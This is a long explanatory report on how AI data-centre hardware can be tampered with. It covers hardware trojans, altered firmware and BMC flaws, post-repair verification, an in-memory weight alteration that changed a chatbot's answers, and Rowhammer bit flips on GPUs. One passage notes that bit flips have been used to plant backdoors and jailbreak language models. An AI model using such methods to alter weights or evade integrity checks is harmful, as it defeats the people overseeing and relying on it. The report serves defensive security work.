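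These charges suggest that senior, trusted people may be willing to falsify the records that show where AI hardware is, although none of the charges involves tampering with a server's circuits or firmware. Maintenance depends on similar records whenever a server leaves for repair and a unit with the same label comes back.

### Rare, or rarely found?

None of the cases above involves an implant in a cluster that trains or runs frontier models. Such tampering may be rare, or it may happen without anyone discovering or disclosing it.

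The best argument that physical tampering is rare is that attackers usually have easier options. If most frontier developers were still short of SL3 in 2025, as Thiergart guessed, a capable state could probably have stolen weights over the network without risking an agent in the building. Frontier weights have also been valuable enough to justify a physical operation for only a few years. Criminals can make money more easily by selling the servers than by altering them.

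However, routine hardware checks uncovered none of the espionage or sabotage cases. The typewriter search began with a warning from abroad, a leak made the interception programme public, and Stuxnet was discovered after it spread beyond its target. Known cases are a biased sample, because the most successful operations may still be secret.

Cash machines are a useful comparison because physical tampering with them leaves an obvious loss, whereas a developer whose weights have been copied still has the weights. In "jackpotting", criminals open a machine and install malware that makes it pay out its cash. The FDIC OIG, the watchdog of the US bank deposit insurer, cites an FBI estimate of 700 cases in 2025, with losses of more than $20 million, or about $29,000 per case. Greig (2026), in *Five plead guilty in latest federal ATM jackpotting case*, reports more than 1,900 incidents since 2020.

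Even a developer that found an implant might not announce it. The US government kept the typewriter discovery secret until CBS reported it eight months later. Companies also have a financial reason to stay quiet. More than two weeks after the 2018 story about Supermicro, the company's shares were still 31% below their price before the story, even though it had denied the claims.

A simple calculation shows how much the absence of a public case would prove. Let *d* be the probability that someone would have found and publicised a given implant by now, and let *n* be the number of implants. If each discovery is independent of the others, the probability that no case is public is:

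(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If *d* were 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, one implant would have a 90% chance of remaining unknown, and five would have a 59% chance of all remaining unknown. For fifty, the chance would fall to about 0.5%. The absence of known cases would therefore be good evidence against widespread tampering but very weak evidence against a few implants in carefully chosen machines.

The calculation probably overstates the chance of detecting large numbers of implants, because discoveries are not independent. Implants of the same design tend to stay hidden or be discovered together. Once the NSA knew what to look for, its staff and the inspectors they trained found fifteen more bugged typewriters. Fifty identical implants in AI servers could all escape the same tests for years.

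The lack of reported tampering is therefore little reassurance to a developer guarding its weights. It should reassure an outside verifier somewhat more, because large-scale tampering is harder to keep secret, although an owner that had tampered with its own hardware would not report it.

Implants in AI clusters are probably still rare, mainly because attackers still have easier methods. As developers improve their network defences, physical access will become more attractive to attackers, and past cases will be a poorer guide to how often they use it.

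## How realistic are malicious circuits in AI hardware?

None of the known cases involves a confirmed change to a chip's own circuitry. Engineers call such a change a hardware trojan. It normally has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is the effect. The trigger might be a rare pattern of data or a counter reaching a very high value. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on locating trojans in chip designs, sorts payloads into four classes: changed function, leaked information, denial of service and degraded performance. In an AI cluster, these could mean wrong answers, stolen secrets, or accelerators that stop working or run slowly.

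Some trojans have no trigger. The magazine Communications of the ACM lists "always on" as one kind of activation, alongside internal and external triggers. Always-on trojans are usually easier to catch because their effects are present whenever anyone tests the chip.

### Why tests rarely meet the trigger

Chip factories use functional tests, which feed inputs to a chip and check the outputs, to find out whether the intended circuits work. A trojan that stays inactive does not stop those circuits from working.

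The number of possible inputs makes it very unlikely that a test will set off a trojan by chance. As *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) notes, a trigger can be a single one of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of *n* input bits. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 64 bits of input, so even this simple operation has

2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹

possible inputs. A tester trying a billion of them per second would need about 585 years to get through them all. A full day of testing with random inputs would have about one chance in 210,000 of hitting the right one.

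The owner of a large cluster could test every 64-bit input in about two days by dividing the inputs among 100,000 accelerators, if all of them had the same trojan. But with a 96-bit trigger, the same cluster would need about 25 million years. A trigger can also depend on a sequence of events or on the chip's internal state, which further increases the number of possibilities. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) concludes that even the most diligent tester will never encounter a well-chosen sequence of unlikely events.

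### Who could change a circuit, and when

Many companies help to make a chip and the server around it, and each has a different kind of access.

| Stage | Who has access | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip designers, and suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks and design software | The circuit, before any chip exists |
| Fabrication | Staff at the foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies), or anyone who intercepts the files sent to it | The pattern that the foundry prints |
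| Packaging | Packaging and testing contractors | What goes into the package with the chip, and which chips pass |
| Board assembly | Board and server manufacturers | The components on the board and the connections between them |
| Servicing | Technicians, repair workshops and suppliers of spares | Whole parts, by replacing them |

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, rates how severe the threat of a trojan is when insiders at different stages work together. The threat scores 10 out of 10 when the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who combines circuit blocks from different suppliers) are all involved. Without the manufacturer it falls to 8, and without the designer to 6. The scores only rank the combinations, so a 6 is not 60% as bad as a 10. The paper ranks designers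 as the strongest adversaries because they know the circuit well enough to choose a very rare trigger, while a manufacturer has to add hardware that an inspector might notice.

Inserting a malicious circuit can take only a few people. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) describes an attacker who swaps one standard building block in a chip's layout for another. One person with access to the files could make the swap, and the foundry's normal production process would then build the change into the chips.

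Sources disagree about whether a trojan can be inserted during maintenance because they consider different kinds of hardware. According to the NIST paper by Rekhi and colleagues, which is about circuits inside a chip, nobody can insert a trojan after the chip is packaged, which rules out its whole working life. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of tampered sensors, treats the sensor and its circuit board as one device. It includes maintenance because a dishonest worker could replace components or add small circuits.

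A technician servicing an AI server cannot rewrite the circuitry of a finished accelerator, because the transistors are microscopic and lie beneath layers of wiring in a sealed package. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are a partial exception. Loading a new file onto these chips reconfigures their circuits, though tampering with that file is closer to tampering with firmware. A technician can also install a part that someone else altered or counterfeited, and may do so without knowing it.

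### Altered and counterfeit parts

Most counterfeit parts are made for profit. In June 2026, TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* reported that a Chinese hardware dealer had bought a counterfeit consumer card that was missing memory and had a piece of plastic in place of the GPU chip. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes a similar fraud, which a repair specialist uncovered. A data centre would discover a plastic GPU when it first switched the machine on.

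Used chips that still work are harder to spot. Rekhi and colleagues note that discarded chips often end up in new hardware and reduce its quality. Osborne's *AI's hidden attack surface* (2026) warns that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) calls cheap counterfeits and salvaged parts the most likely supply-chain problem, and says they are usually not a security issue in themselves. But the skills and equipment for making convincing fakes also make implants cheaper.

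Margin Research quotes estimates by the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang that one type of implant would cost in the low tens of thousands of dollars and another in the middle hundreds of thousands. Both costs are beyond the budget of RAND's OC2 attackers but within that of an OC3 crime group. Supply chain attacks can be much cheaper. *Supply Chain Security Talk* (bunnie, 2019) gives a range that starts at a penny and a few seconds of work.

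None of these sums would be enough to make a working copy of a frontier accelerator. Few factories can make such chips, and Yang and colleagues cite a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion to set up by 2020. The simpler components in a server are much easier to imitate, so an operator that checks the origin of its GPUs but not of its other spares is failing to check the more likely targets.

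Checking a part is also harder than checking a program. A computer can check a program's digital fingerprint just before running it and block an altered copy. Hardware has no equivalent, bunnie explains, because checking every transistor and wire means taking the part to pieces. A buyer therefore has to inspect a part, or a sample from the same batch, and trust that nobody swaps or alters anything afterwards. The original inspection also doesn't cover replacement parts installed during repairs.

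An honest workforce gives no protection against altered spare parts. The earlier estimate for a large cluster was 2,300 to 9,100 server openings a year. If each opening ended with a new part and 1% of spares had been altered, honest technicians would install 23 to 91 altered parts a year. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody has published a real figure.

The chip industry wants better records of where parts come from. NIST (2026) describes an April 2025 workshop attended mainly by chip and design-software companies such as AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Participants named traceability as their top goal for both the following year and 2028–2029. They later agreed to bring in the companies that buy chips, including the operators of the largest data centres.

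### What researchers have built

Researchers have been making hardware trojans for almost twenty years to find out what is possible. In 2008, King, Tucek and colleagues added 1,341 logic gates to an open-source processor and gained complete access to the computer running on it (*Designing and implementing malicious hardware*). The paper puts the increase in gates at 0.08%, while the university's announcement puts the change at under 2% of the processor's circuits (LaMontagne and Applequist, 2008, *Research Team Develops Malicious Hardware*). An earlier trojan from IBM could only steal a particular kind of encryption key, but King and colleagues showed that a small change to a general-purpose processor could support many different attacks on the software above it.

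In 2013, another group showed that a trojan need not add any circuitry. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), the extended version of that work, describes altering the doping of existing transistors, which determines how they conduct. Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* reports that the group tested the idea on the design of a random-number generator in Intel processors. That target was worrying because encryption keys depend on random numbers. The changes were not undetectable, however, and *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) soon showed that electron and ion-beam imaging could make them visible.

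In 2016, Yang and colleagues had a malicious processor manufactured, the first that anyone had made openly. Their trojan, A2, was an analog circuit, which works with continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros, and it could be as small as a single added gate. It gave an ordinary program full control of the processor, and a varied set of normal test programs did not trigger it. The researchers assumed that the chip's designers were honest and the foundry was not, so A2 showed that a foundry could insert such a trojan without the designers' help. According to Communications of the ACM's *Are Computer Chips the New Security Threat?*, the researchers made 100 of the chips and gave some to government officials and industry executives.

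In the work closest to AI hardware and to maintenance, *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) put a trojan in a commercial machine-learning accelerator running a traffic-sign recognition model. When a particular pattern appeared in the image, the system mistook a stop sign for a right-of-way sign. The trojan increased the size of the circuit by 0.24% and replaced 30 of the model's parameters, or 0.069%. The stored copy of the model did not change, so checking the file would not have revealed the attack.

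This attack needs access twice, first before or during manufacture and again once the device is in use. For a car, Warnecke and colleagues suggest that a routine inspection could provide the later access. Different people could do the two parts without knowing the details of each other's work, so someone on a service visit could make use of a trojan that somebody else had put in the chip years earlier. The researchers consider the attack realistic for states and multinational corporations. However, their figures imply a model of only about 43,000 parameters, and they did not show that the method would work on a frontier model, which is many millions of times larger.

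### Recent work on accelerators

Studies from 2025 and 2026 extend this line of research, but mostly on small systems. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) tampered with software that converts a trained model into an accelerator circuit on an FPGA. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 82.8 percentage points, depending on the version of the trojan. At worst, a model that had recognised 93% of handwritten digits recognised only 10%, no better than guessing. Speed and power use hardly changed. The experiment used an inexpensive development board and two small image models, so it is better evidence about weak checks in design software than about data-centre GPUs.

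*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a foundry or design supplier that makes an accelerator's arithmetic circuits wear out early. The chip would pass its tests when new and start making errors later. In a data centre, technicians could easily mistake these errors for ordinary hardware failure.

Dorschel and colleagues studied how well inspectors can see trojans by comparing electron microscope images of four chips, made with manufacturing processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Every chip had building blocks that did different jobs but looked the same or nearly the same, and the 28-nanometre chip was markedly more susceptible. Frontier accelerators use much finer processes, so the problem may be worse for them, but the researchers did not test any. They also propose a remedy in which designers identify the look-alikes in advance and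 leave them out, with little effect on chip area or speed.

The published research leaves large gaps. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) states that trojans in GPUs or TPUs could corrupt models, insert backdoors or extract information, but it summarises earlier literature and reports no such trojan of its own. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (2025), found that security research had concentrated on GPUs, with little attention to TPUs and newer AI chips, and that there was no standard platform for testing accelerators' security. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) points to size as a further difficulty, since industrial designs have millions of nodes and connections. None of these studies demonstrates a working trojan in a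 data-centre GPU.

### Would anyone bother?

Sceptics can point to the lack of confirmed cases. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice, and *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024) still found a "striking lack" of publicly confirmed examples. Sahu gives four possible reasons: well-designed backdoors are very hard to detect, the payoff is poor for the risk, an attacker can pass a backdoor off as an accident, and the hardware industry is reluctant to disclose flaws. Only the poor payoff is a reason to think that trojans are rare, since the other three could explain why existing trojans have not been publicly confirmed.

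Researchers may agree that a chip has a weakness but disagree about whether anyone put it there on purpose. In *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, Schneier (2012) relayed researchers' claim to have found a backdoor in a chip designed by an American company and made in a Chinese factory. Another researcher replied that backdoors were common and that this one was not malicious.

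Designing a chip can take years, so an attacker who wants to plant a trojan has to commit long before the target model exists. One expert told Communications of the ACM that a chip company caught planting one would most likely go out of business. That risk might not deter a rogue employee or a foreign intelligence service, but a spy who wants a model's weights usually has quicker routes, such as the network. A spy using a trojan would also still have to get the weights out of the building, although an encryption key is far smaller and so would be easier to get out.

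The main reply is that a trojan lasts and can reach a whole fleet. Dorschel and colleagues point out that nobody can patch or remove a malicious circuit once the chip exists, and it may keep working for the life of the device. Someone who alters a design or a production pattern can affect every chip made from it. Warnecke and colleagues imagine an attacker who puts a dormant trojan in every vehicle and activates it only in chosen ones. In 2008, King and colleagues expected governments and organised crime to pay for malicious processors if the attacks were valuable enough, and frontier models have made AI accelerators much more valuable targets than the processors of that time. IAPS, drawing on 21 security experts, includes hardware supply chain attacks among the neglected threats to AI data centres.

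Chip companies have also become less dismissive. Matthew Hicks, who helped develop A2, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that manufacturers once laughed him "out of the room" but big companies now wanted to work with his laboratory. He expects the next attacks to come at the design stage, where inserting a trojan is much easier than at a foundry.

The argument about reach applies to people with access to a design or a factory. A corrupt technician would need help from someone with access to the manufacturing process to obtain a trojaned accelerator, so this kind of attack is not realistic for a technician acting alone. An altered version of a simpler part is more plausible, especially if a criminal group or an intelligence service supplies it. A few states could probably produce a trojan in the accelerator itself, but they have had little reason to use one while easier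 methods still work.

An outside verifier has a different worry when the company being checked designs its own accelerators, as Google does. Rekhi and colleagues consider this position the most dangerous, and the company would not need a technician's help to insert a malicious circuit.

Persistence also carries a risk for the attacker. Malicious software can delete itself, but a trojan stays in the chip as physical evidence.

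## What can altered firmware do, and why does it last?

Installing new firmware is an ordinary part of a technician's job, though a technician cannot rewrite the circuits of a finished chip. Firmware can last as long as the part that stores it, but someone with the right access can replace it in minutes. It runs before the operating system and its security software, so a malicious version can interfere with both as they load.

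### How a server starts

A server starts in stages, and each stage loads the next. The BMC starts first, as soon as the machine is plugged in. When someone switches the server on, the host processor runs a small program fixed in the chip, which loads the host firmware. This firmware, which follows the UEFI standard on most servers, sets up the memory, drives and network cards. It then loads a boot loader, a short program that starts the operating system. The GPUs, network cards and drives start their own firmware separately.

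With secure boot, each stage checks the next one before running it. The manufacturer calculates a hash of the firmware, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and signs it with a secret key. The server holds the matching public key. Each stage recalculates the next stage's hash and uses the public key to check it against the signed value. If they differ, the server stops or switches to a backup copy.

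The fixed code in the processor checks the host firmware, the host firmware checks the boot loader, and the boot loader checks the operating system. No earlier stage checks the fixed code, which is the root of trust, so manufacturers put it where nobody can rewrite it. An attacker who controls one stage can make it approve anything that follows. A programming mistake in one stage can be just as damaging, even when every signature is genuine.

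A valid signature shows who approved the firmware, but the firmware may still contain flaws. An old version with a known flaw keeps its valid signature, which is why manufacturers add rollback protection. The checks happen at start-up, so a server that runs for months without restarting isn't checked during that time.

The name Secure Boot can also mislead, because this UEFI feature covers only the steps after the host firmware has started. An owner who confirms that it is on still doesn't know whether the host firmware itself was checked. That check takes another mechanism, such as Intel's Boot Guard. *Signed Recovery*, part of a guide to the open-source UEFI code EDK II, lists Boot Guard as a way to detect corruption.

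### Why a clean reinstall may not help

Reinstalling the operating system rewrites the contents of a drive. The host firmware is usually in a separate memory chip on the main board, and the BMC has its own storage. NIST notes that the host firmware's chip keeps its contents without power. Replacing the drive removes the drive's own firmware but leaves the other firmware in place, so the old firmware still controls how the new operating system starts.

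In 2019, the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker could put malicious firmware in the BMC of a cloud server rented as a whole machine, and that the firmware would stay there when the next customer took over. An AI developer that rents its cluster therefore has to consider previous customers, as well as technicians, as possible sources of tampering.

Malicious host firmware could contribute to theft, sabotage and false evidence. Unless the operator uses confidential computing, firmware that controls the operating system can read the unencrypted weights in host memory. It could also turn off security software, report a false version number or stop the machine from starting.

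### Why the BMC matters

The BMC is an attractive target because its normal functions require so much control over the server. Staff use it to install firmware, change start-up settings and recover broken machines. Security software on the host generally cannot monitor the BMC.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* examines a BMC firmware package that is common in data centres. The package comes from American Megatrends (AMI), whose firmware many server manufacturers use. Working without the source code, NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities, ranging from poor password handling to memory errors, and wrote working exploits for nine of them. One flaw let an attacker run code before logging in. The firmware also lacked defences against memory errors that modern systems normally have, which made the attacks easier.

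From the BMC, the team gained control of the host's operating system without its password. Secure boot was off on the test machine, but the researchers confirmed that they could turn it off from the BMC. The start-up chain can therefore depend on a separate computer that many owners pay little attention to.

AMI patched the flaws and coordinated the fixes with its customers. NVIDIA advises owners to keep BMCs on an isolated network, install patches quickly, log changes to firmware and settings, ask suppliers how they build and test the firmware, and insist on the missing defences. Isolation is probably the most useful of these steps against outsiders, but it protects less against a technician, who may need the management network for ordinary work.

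Attackers have already exploited a BMC flaw. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a login bypass in AMI's MegaRAC firmware to its list of vulnerabilities with evidence of active exploitation. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and, citing Eclypsium, describes it as the first BMC flaw on the list. AMI had disclosed it three and a half months before CISA listed it. CISA's notice does not identify the victims, so it doesn't show whether an AI cluster was among them.

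Many owners have not taken the basic precaution of keeping their BMCs off the internet. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that the security company runZero found 86,000 exposed BMCs and more than a dozen new flaws in products from HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others. Frontier AI developers probably own few of these machines, because they have better security teams than most. Switching to open-source firmware does not remove the problem either. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical login flaws in versions of OpenBMC, the main open-source alternative.

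AI companies have begun to test this equipment themselves. The AI cloud company CoreWeave found a flaw in Supermicro's BMC firmware that could let an attacker permanently compromise the controller, according to a Supermicro advisory. The attacker would first need administrator rights.

### Signature checks that failed

Several advisories from 2025 and 2026 concern firmware that had signature checks, but whose checks an attacker could bypass.

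| Affected firmware | What failed | Access needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro BMCs, two flaws, about 110 models | Signature check on updates | Administrator rights | New BMC firmware |
| Supermicro BMCs, two later flaws, many of the same models | Signature check on updates | Administrator rights | New BMC firmware; some models need an intermediate version first |
| Host firmware from AMI, Cisco, GIGABYTE and some Insyde customers | Secure boot | Ability to change start-up settings | Updates from individual vendors |
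| Host firmware built on EDK II | Secure boot | Network access while the server starts over the network | Source code fixed; vendor updates still arriving |

A faulty check can be hard to repair, as Supermicro's case shows. The company fixed one flaw early in 2025. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* (2025), researchers at the security company Binarly then found a way around the fix, and a second flaw that also defeated the BMC's root of trust. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* lists new firmware for both. Binarly later found two more flaws in the same kind of check, which Supermicro addressed in another advisory. Supermicro knew of no malicious use of any of the four.

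All four flaws require administrator rights, so they are harder for an outsider to use. But a technician who updates BMC firmware may already have those rights. The signature check is then the main obstacle to installing malicious firmware, and it did not work on these machines.

The flaw in the third row comes from a maintenance tool. CERT Coordination Center's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (2026) explains that many manufacturers include a diagnostic program in the host firmware for service and support. The firmware is supposed to block this program when secure boot is on, but a researcher at Eclypsium found that an attacker could get past the block and run unauthorised code before the operating system loads. Such code could survive restarts and, in some cases, reinstallation of the operating system.

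CERT notified most vendors in April 2026 and published its note in September. Of the 22 vendors it lists, four were affected, two were not, and the status of the other 16, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, was still unknown. Insyde thought most of its customers were safe because they do not include the tool where secure boot would let it run unsigned. Removing an unneeded service tool is thus better protection than trying to block it.

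The EDK II flaw has the widest reach. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, says virtually all suppliers of UEFI firmware use the code extensively. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that AI models at the two companies found the flaw independently, Google's in May and Anthropic's in September. The faulty code dated from 2008, and that part of EDK II had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

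In Google's laboratory test, a server started an unsigned operating system even though secure boot was on. An attacker needs no password but must reach the server over the network during a short period and know which firmware build it runs. Without knowing the build, an attacker can still crash the machine. The malicious code runs only once, but it can install other code that runs at every start.

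Companies often start servers over the network when they reinstall many machines at once. Reinstalling a server to clean it after a repair could therefore expose it to attack through this flaw. An owner can reduce the risk by installing the firmware fix first and reinstalling on a separate, closely controlled network.

The flaw's discoverers had planned to disclose it in January 2027, but AMI publicly posted a description and a fix in September 2026, giving attackers a chance to study the flaw before most servers had the update. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Each manufacturer has to build and test it for its own models, and each operator then has to install it. AI is likely to uncover firmware flaws faster than this process can fix them.

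### Which protections stop whom

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* divide firmware defences into protection against unauthorised changes, detection of those changes, and recovery from them. Remote attackers and technicians can both misuse the update process, but only a technician or someone in a repair workshop can work directly on the chip that stores the firmware or replace the part that contains it.

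| Change | Who can make it | Main defence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a false update | Remote attacker or technician | Signed updates and rollback protection | A faulty check or a stolen signing key |
| Overwriting firmware from software on the server | Remote attacker or technician | Hardware-protected storage | Flaws in code that is allowed to write |
| Changing the storage chip directly | Technician or workshop | Start-up check by a separate root of trust, then recovery from a trusted copy | Settings that the check does not cover |
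| Replacing a whole component | Technician or workshop | Proof of the new part's identity | A genuine part that someone has altered |

A server needs both signed updates and protected storage, because each blocks a different attack. *Asset*, another part of the EDK II guide, points out that an attacker might rewrite unlocked storage directly, or send a malicious update if the server does not authenticate updates. The two defences can also fail together. According to *Signed Capsule Update*, the code that verifies an update runs while it can still unlock the storage, so an attacker who takes over that code can both approve false firmware and write it.

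Detection and recovery matter more than locks when someone has physical access, because a lock enforced by the server's own software may not stop a person working directly on the chip. AMI describes NIST's grades for firmware security, in which a "protected" platform resists changes, a "recoverable" one detects and repairs them, and a "resilient" one does both. A machine that technicians regularly open needs to be at least recoverable.

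Recovery requires a clean copy of the firmware that the attacker could not also change. The server has to check the copy's signature before using it. It should also reject copies that are too old, because restoring one could replace malicious firmware with vulnerable firmware. A copy kept elsewhere is safer from on-site tampering, but the server then needs a trustworthy way to fetch it.

Many server owners add a separate security chip to check firmware. *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations* explains that the processor's built-in checks cover only a limited part of the machine. OpenPRoT offers an open specification for such a root of trust, so outsiders can examine the design. One chip may still not cover everything. A disk controller, for example, has its own firmware and may need its own chain of trust, according to Myerson's advice in the trade publication TechTarget.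 Because the security chip is a separate part on the board, a technician could also replace it.

### Checking a machine after a repair

The owner's check has to begin before the repair, with an inventory of every component that runs firmware. The inventory should record each component's serial number, firmware version and the hash of its stored code. Without it, a reviewer cannot tell an authorised replacement from an unexplained one. Poor records similarly hampered the Moscow embassy investigation.

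When the machine returns, staff compare its parts with the inventory and the work order. They then read the firmware from each component and compare its hash with a known-good value from the manufacturer. A version number is much weaker evidence, because an attacker can leave it unchanged while altering the code. Settings must be checked separately because they legitimately differ between machines, so a single reference hash will not match them all.

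Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a commercial version of this process, with a database of more than 15 million known-good firmware hashes. The company says its product covers GPUs as well as servers and network equipment, and that owners can run it before installation, between training runs and at disposal. The paper is a sales document addressed to the US military and gives no detection rates or independent test results. The database helps only if it includes the exact firmware on the machine, which may be difficult to ensure for new accelerators and for firmware versions made for a single customer.

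Scan results are harder to handle in a large cluster. At about seventy management interfaces per rack, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 72-GPU racks would have about 97,000 of them. If a check wrongly flagged one in a thousand, every full scan would produce about 97 false alarms, not counting those from firmware in GPUs and drives. Machines returning from repair are easier to manage. If six to 25 servers are opened a day, as estimated earlier, an hour of expert attention for each would take at most 25 hours a day, which is little work for a cluster of that size.

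Reinstalling firmware avoids some of the difficulty of deciding whether it is suspicious. The owner installs a signed, current version on every component that allows it, whether or not the comparison found a difference, then restores the approved settings and checks again. Staff should save a copy of the old firmware first, because overwriting it destroys evidence of tampering. They also have to reinstall firmware across the whole machine, because a clean host offers little assurance if a compromised BMC can alter it again.

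Comparing firmware with the expected code and reinstalling it both usually depend on the component under suspicion. When a scanning program requests a component's firmware, that same firmware often supplies the response, so a malicious version could return the expected code instead of its own. It could also report a successful update while staying in place. A matching hash is therefore good evidence only if the part that read the storage and calculated the hash was unaltered.

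An owner can get more reliable evidence if a separate root of trust reads the storage before the component starts, or if a trusted workshop reads it while the component is off. It can also help if the component's fixed start-up code measures its firmware and signs the result, which is the basis of attestation. Each method still relies on a reader that the owner has not checked in the same way. After a repair, the most useful reader is one that the technician could not have touched.

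## Could tampering change a model's behaviour without being noticed?

An attacker whose firmware can read a running model's weights may also be able to change them. In October 2026, Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, changed a model's answers by altering the model in memory.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

Tampering with AI hardware can change a chatbot's answers, according to research first reported by CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two altered answers. The model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. An attack of this kind takes less than a minute, and users see no sign of it.

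The attacker first needs considerable access. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), they must control either the BMC or a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, on a server whose relevant protections are off. From the DPU, an attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory. Eclypsium altered the weights remotely, but technicians often have BMC access as part of their job. They may also be responsible for restoring a server's protective settings after a repair.

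Companies usually check a model before they load it. NVIDIA, for example, signs the models it publishes, together with a list of hashes, one for each file. A check before loading cannot reveal a change made afterwards. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's report on this "integrity gap" between the files that passed the check and the state that produces the answers. The parts of that state an attacker could change include the weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and any adapter (a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model for a particular task).

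Garland (2026) writes in Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that the compromise stayed "outside the visibility of traditional security controls". That is plausible because the BMC and the DPU both run independently of the host.

A wrong medical answer might alarm someone, but Eclypsium's report, quoted in Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026), also describes subtler possibilities. A small change could make a model that writes software more likely to weaken security checks or choose an unsafe component. The flaw would then spread to other computers through the code, and restoring the model's weights would not remove it.

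Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells monitoring for AI data centres. Eclypsium (2025) also announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups ten months before the demonstration. But Kalaycı reports that two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible. NVIDIA's involvement also supports the findings, since the company had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own platform.

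NVIDIA's spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access protections block them. Eclypsium answered that protections work only if owners configure and use them properly. These positions are compatible, and the main uncertainty is how many AI clusters run with the protections off, since anyone who can write to a model's memory can change the model. There appear to be no public figures on this.

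Eclypsium advises securing the machines as well as the models. Geller adds that AI developers need safeguards and that their business customers need to oversee them. For maintenance, the most useful precaution is to confirm that memory protections are on before a repaired server returns to service.

### One flipped bit

Electrical interference can also change a model's weights. Memory stores each bit as a charge, and rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker can cause this by running a program on the same GPU, without physical access or administrator rights.

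Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this to the memory of a separate GPU. The University of Toronto team used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with error correction turned off. One flipped bit cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image recognition model, from 80.26% to 0.08%, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Four other models collapsed in the same way.

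One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store weights. These models used 16-bit numbers, in which some bits hold the digits and others hold an exponent, the power of two that sets the number's scale. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by

2¹⁶ = 65,536

so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps everything around it. Two other flips landed among the digits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

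The damage was therefore either obvious or negligible, unlike Eclypsium's targeted changes. Several well-chosen bit flips could be subtler. The Toronto team cites earlier work that used such flips to plant backdoors in models, and a study that used at most 25 flips to jailbreak language models, making them ignore their safety rules.

The team found no bit flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA recommended error correction, which stores extra check bits alongside the data. It can correct one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. Error correction slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

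Error correction is no longer a complete defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as earlier GPU attacks, on four workstation GPUs (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one crashed the GPU. The team also gained full control of the host computer.

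The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* extends this result to all four GPUs, but the researchers could turn on error correction only for the A6000, because the other three were in a cloud that did not offer the option.

Schneier reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that two other groups had already taken over host computers by flipping bits on NVIDIA cards, but only with the IOMMU off. The IOMMU limits which memory each attached device can reach, and it is often off by default.

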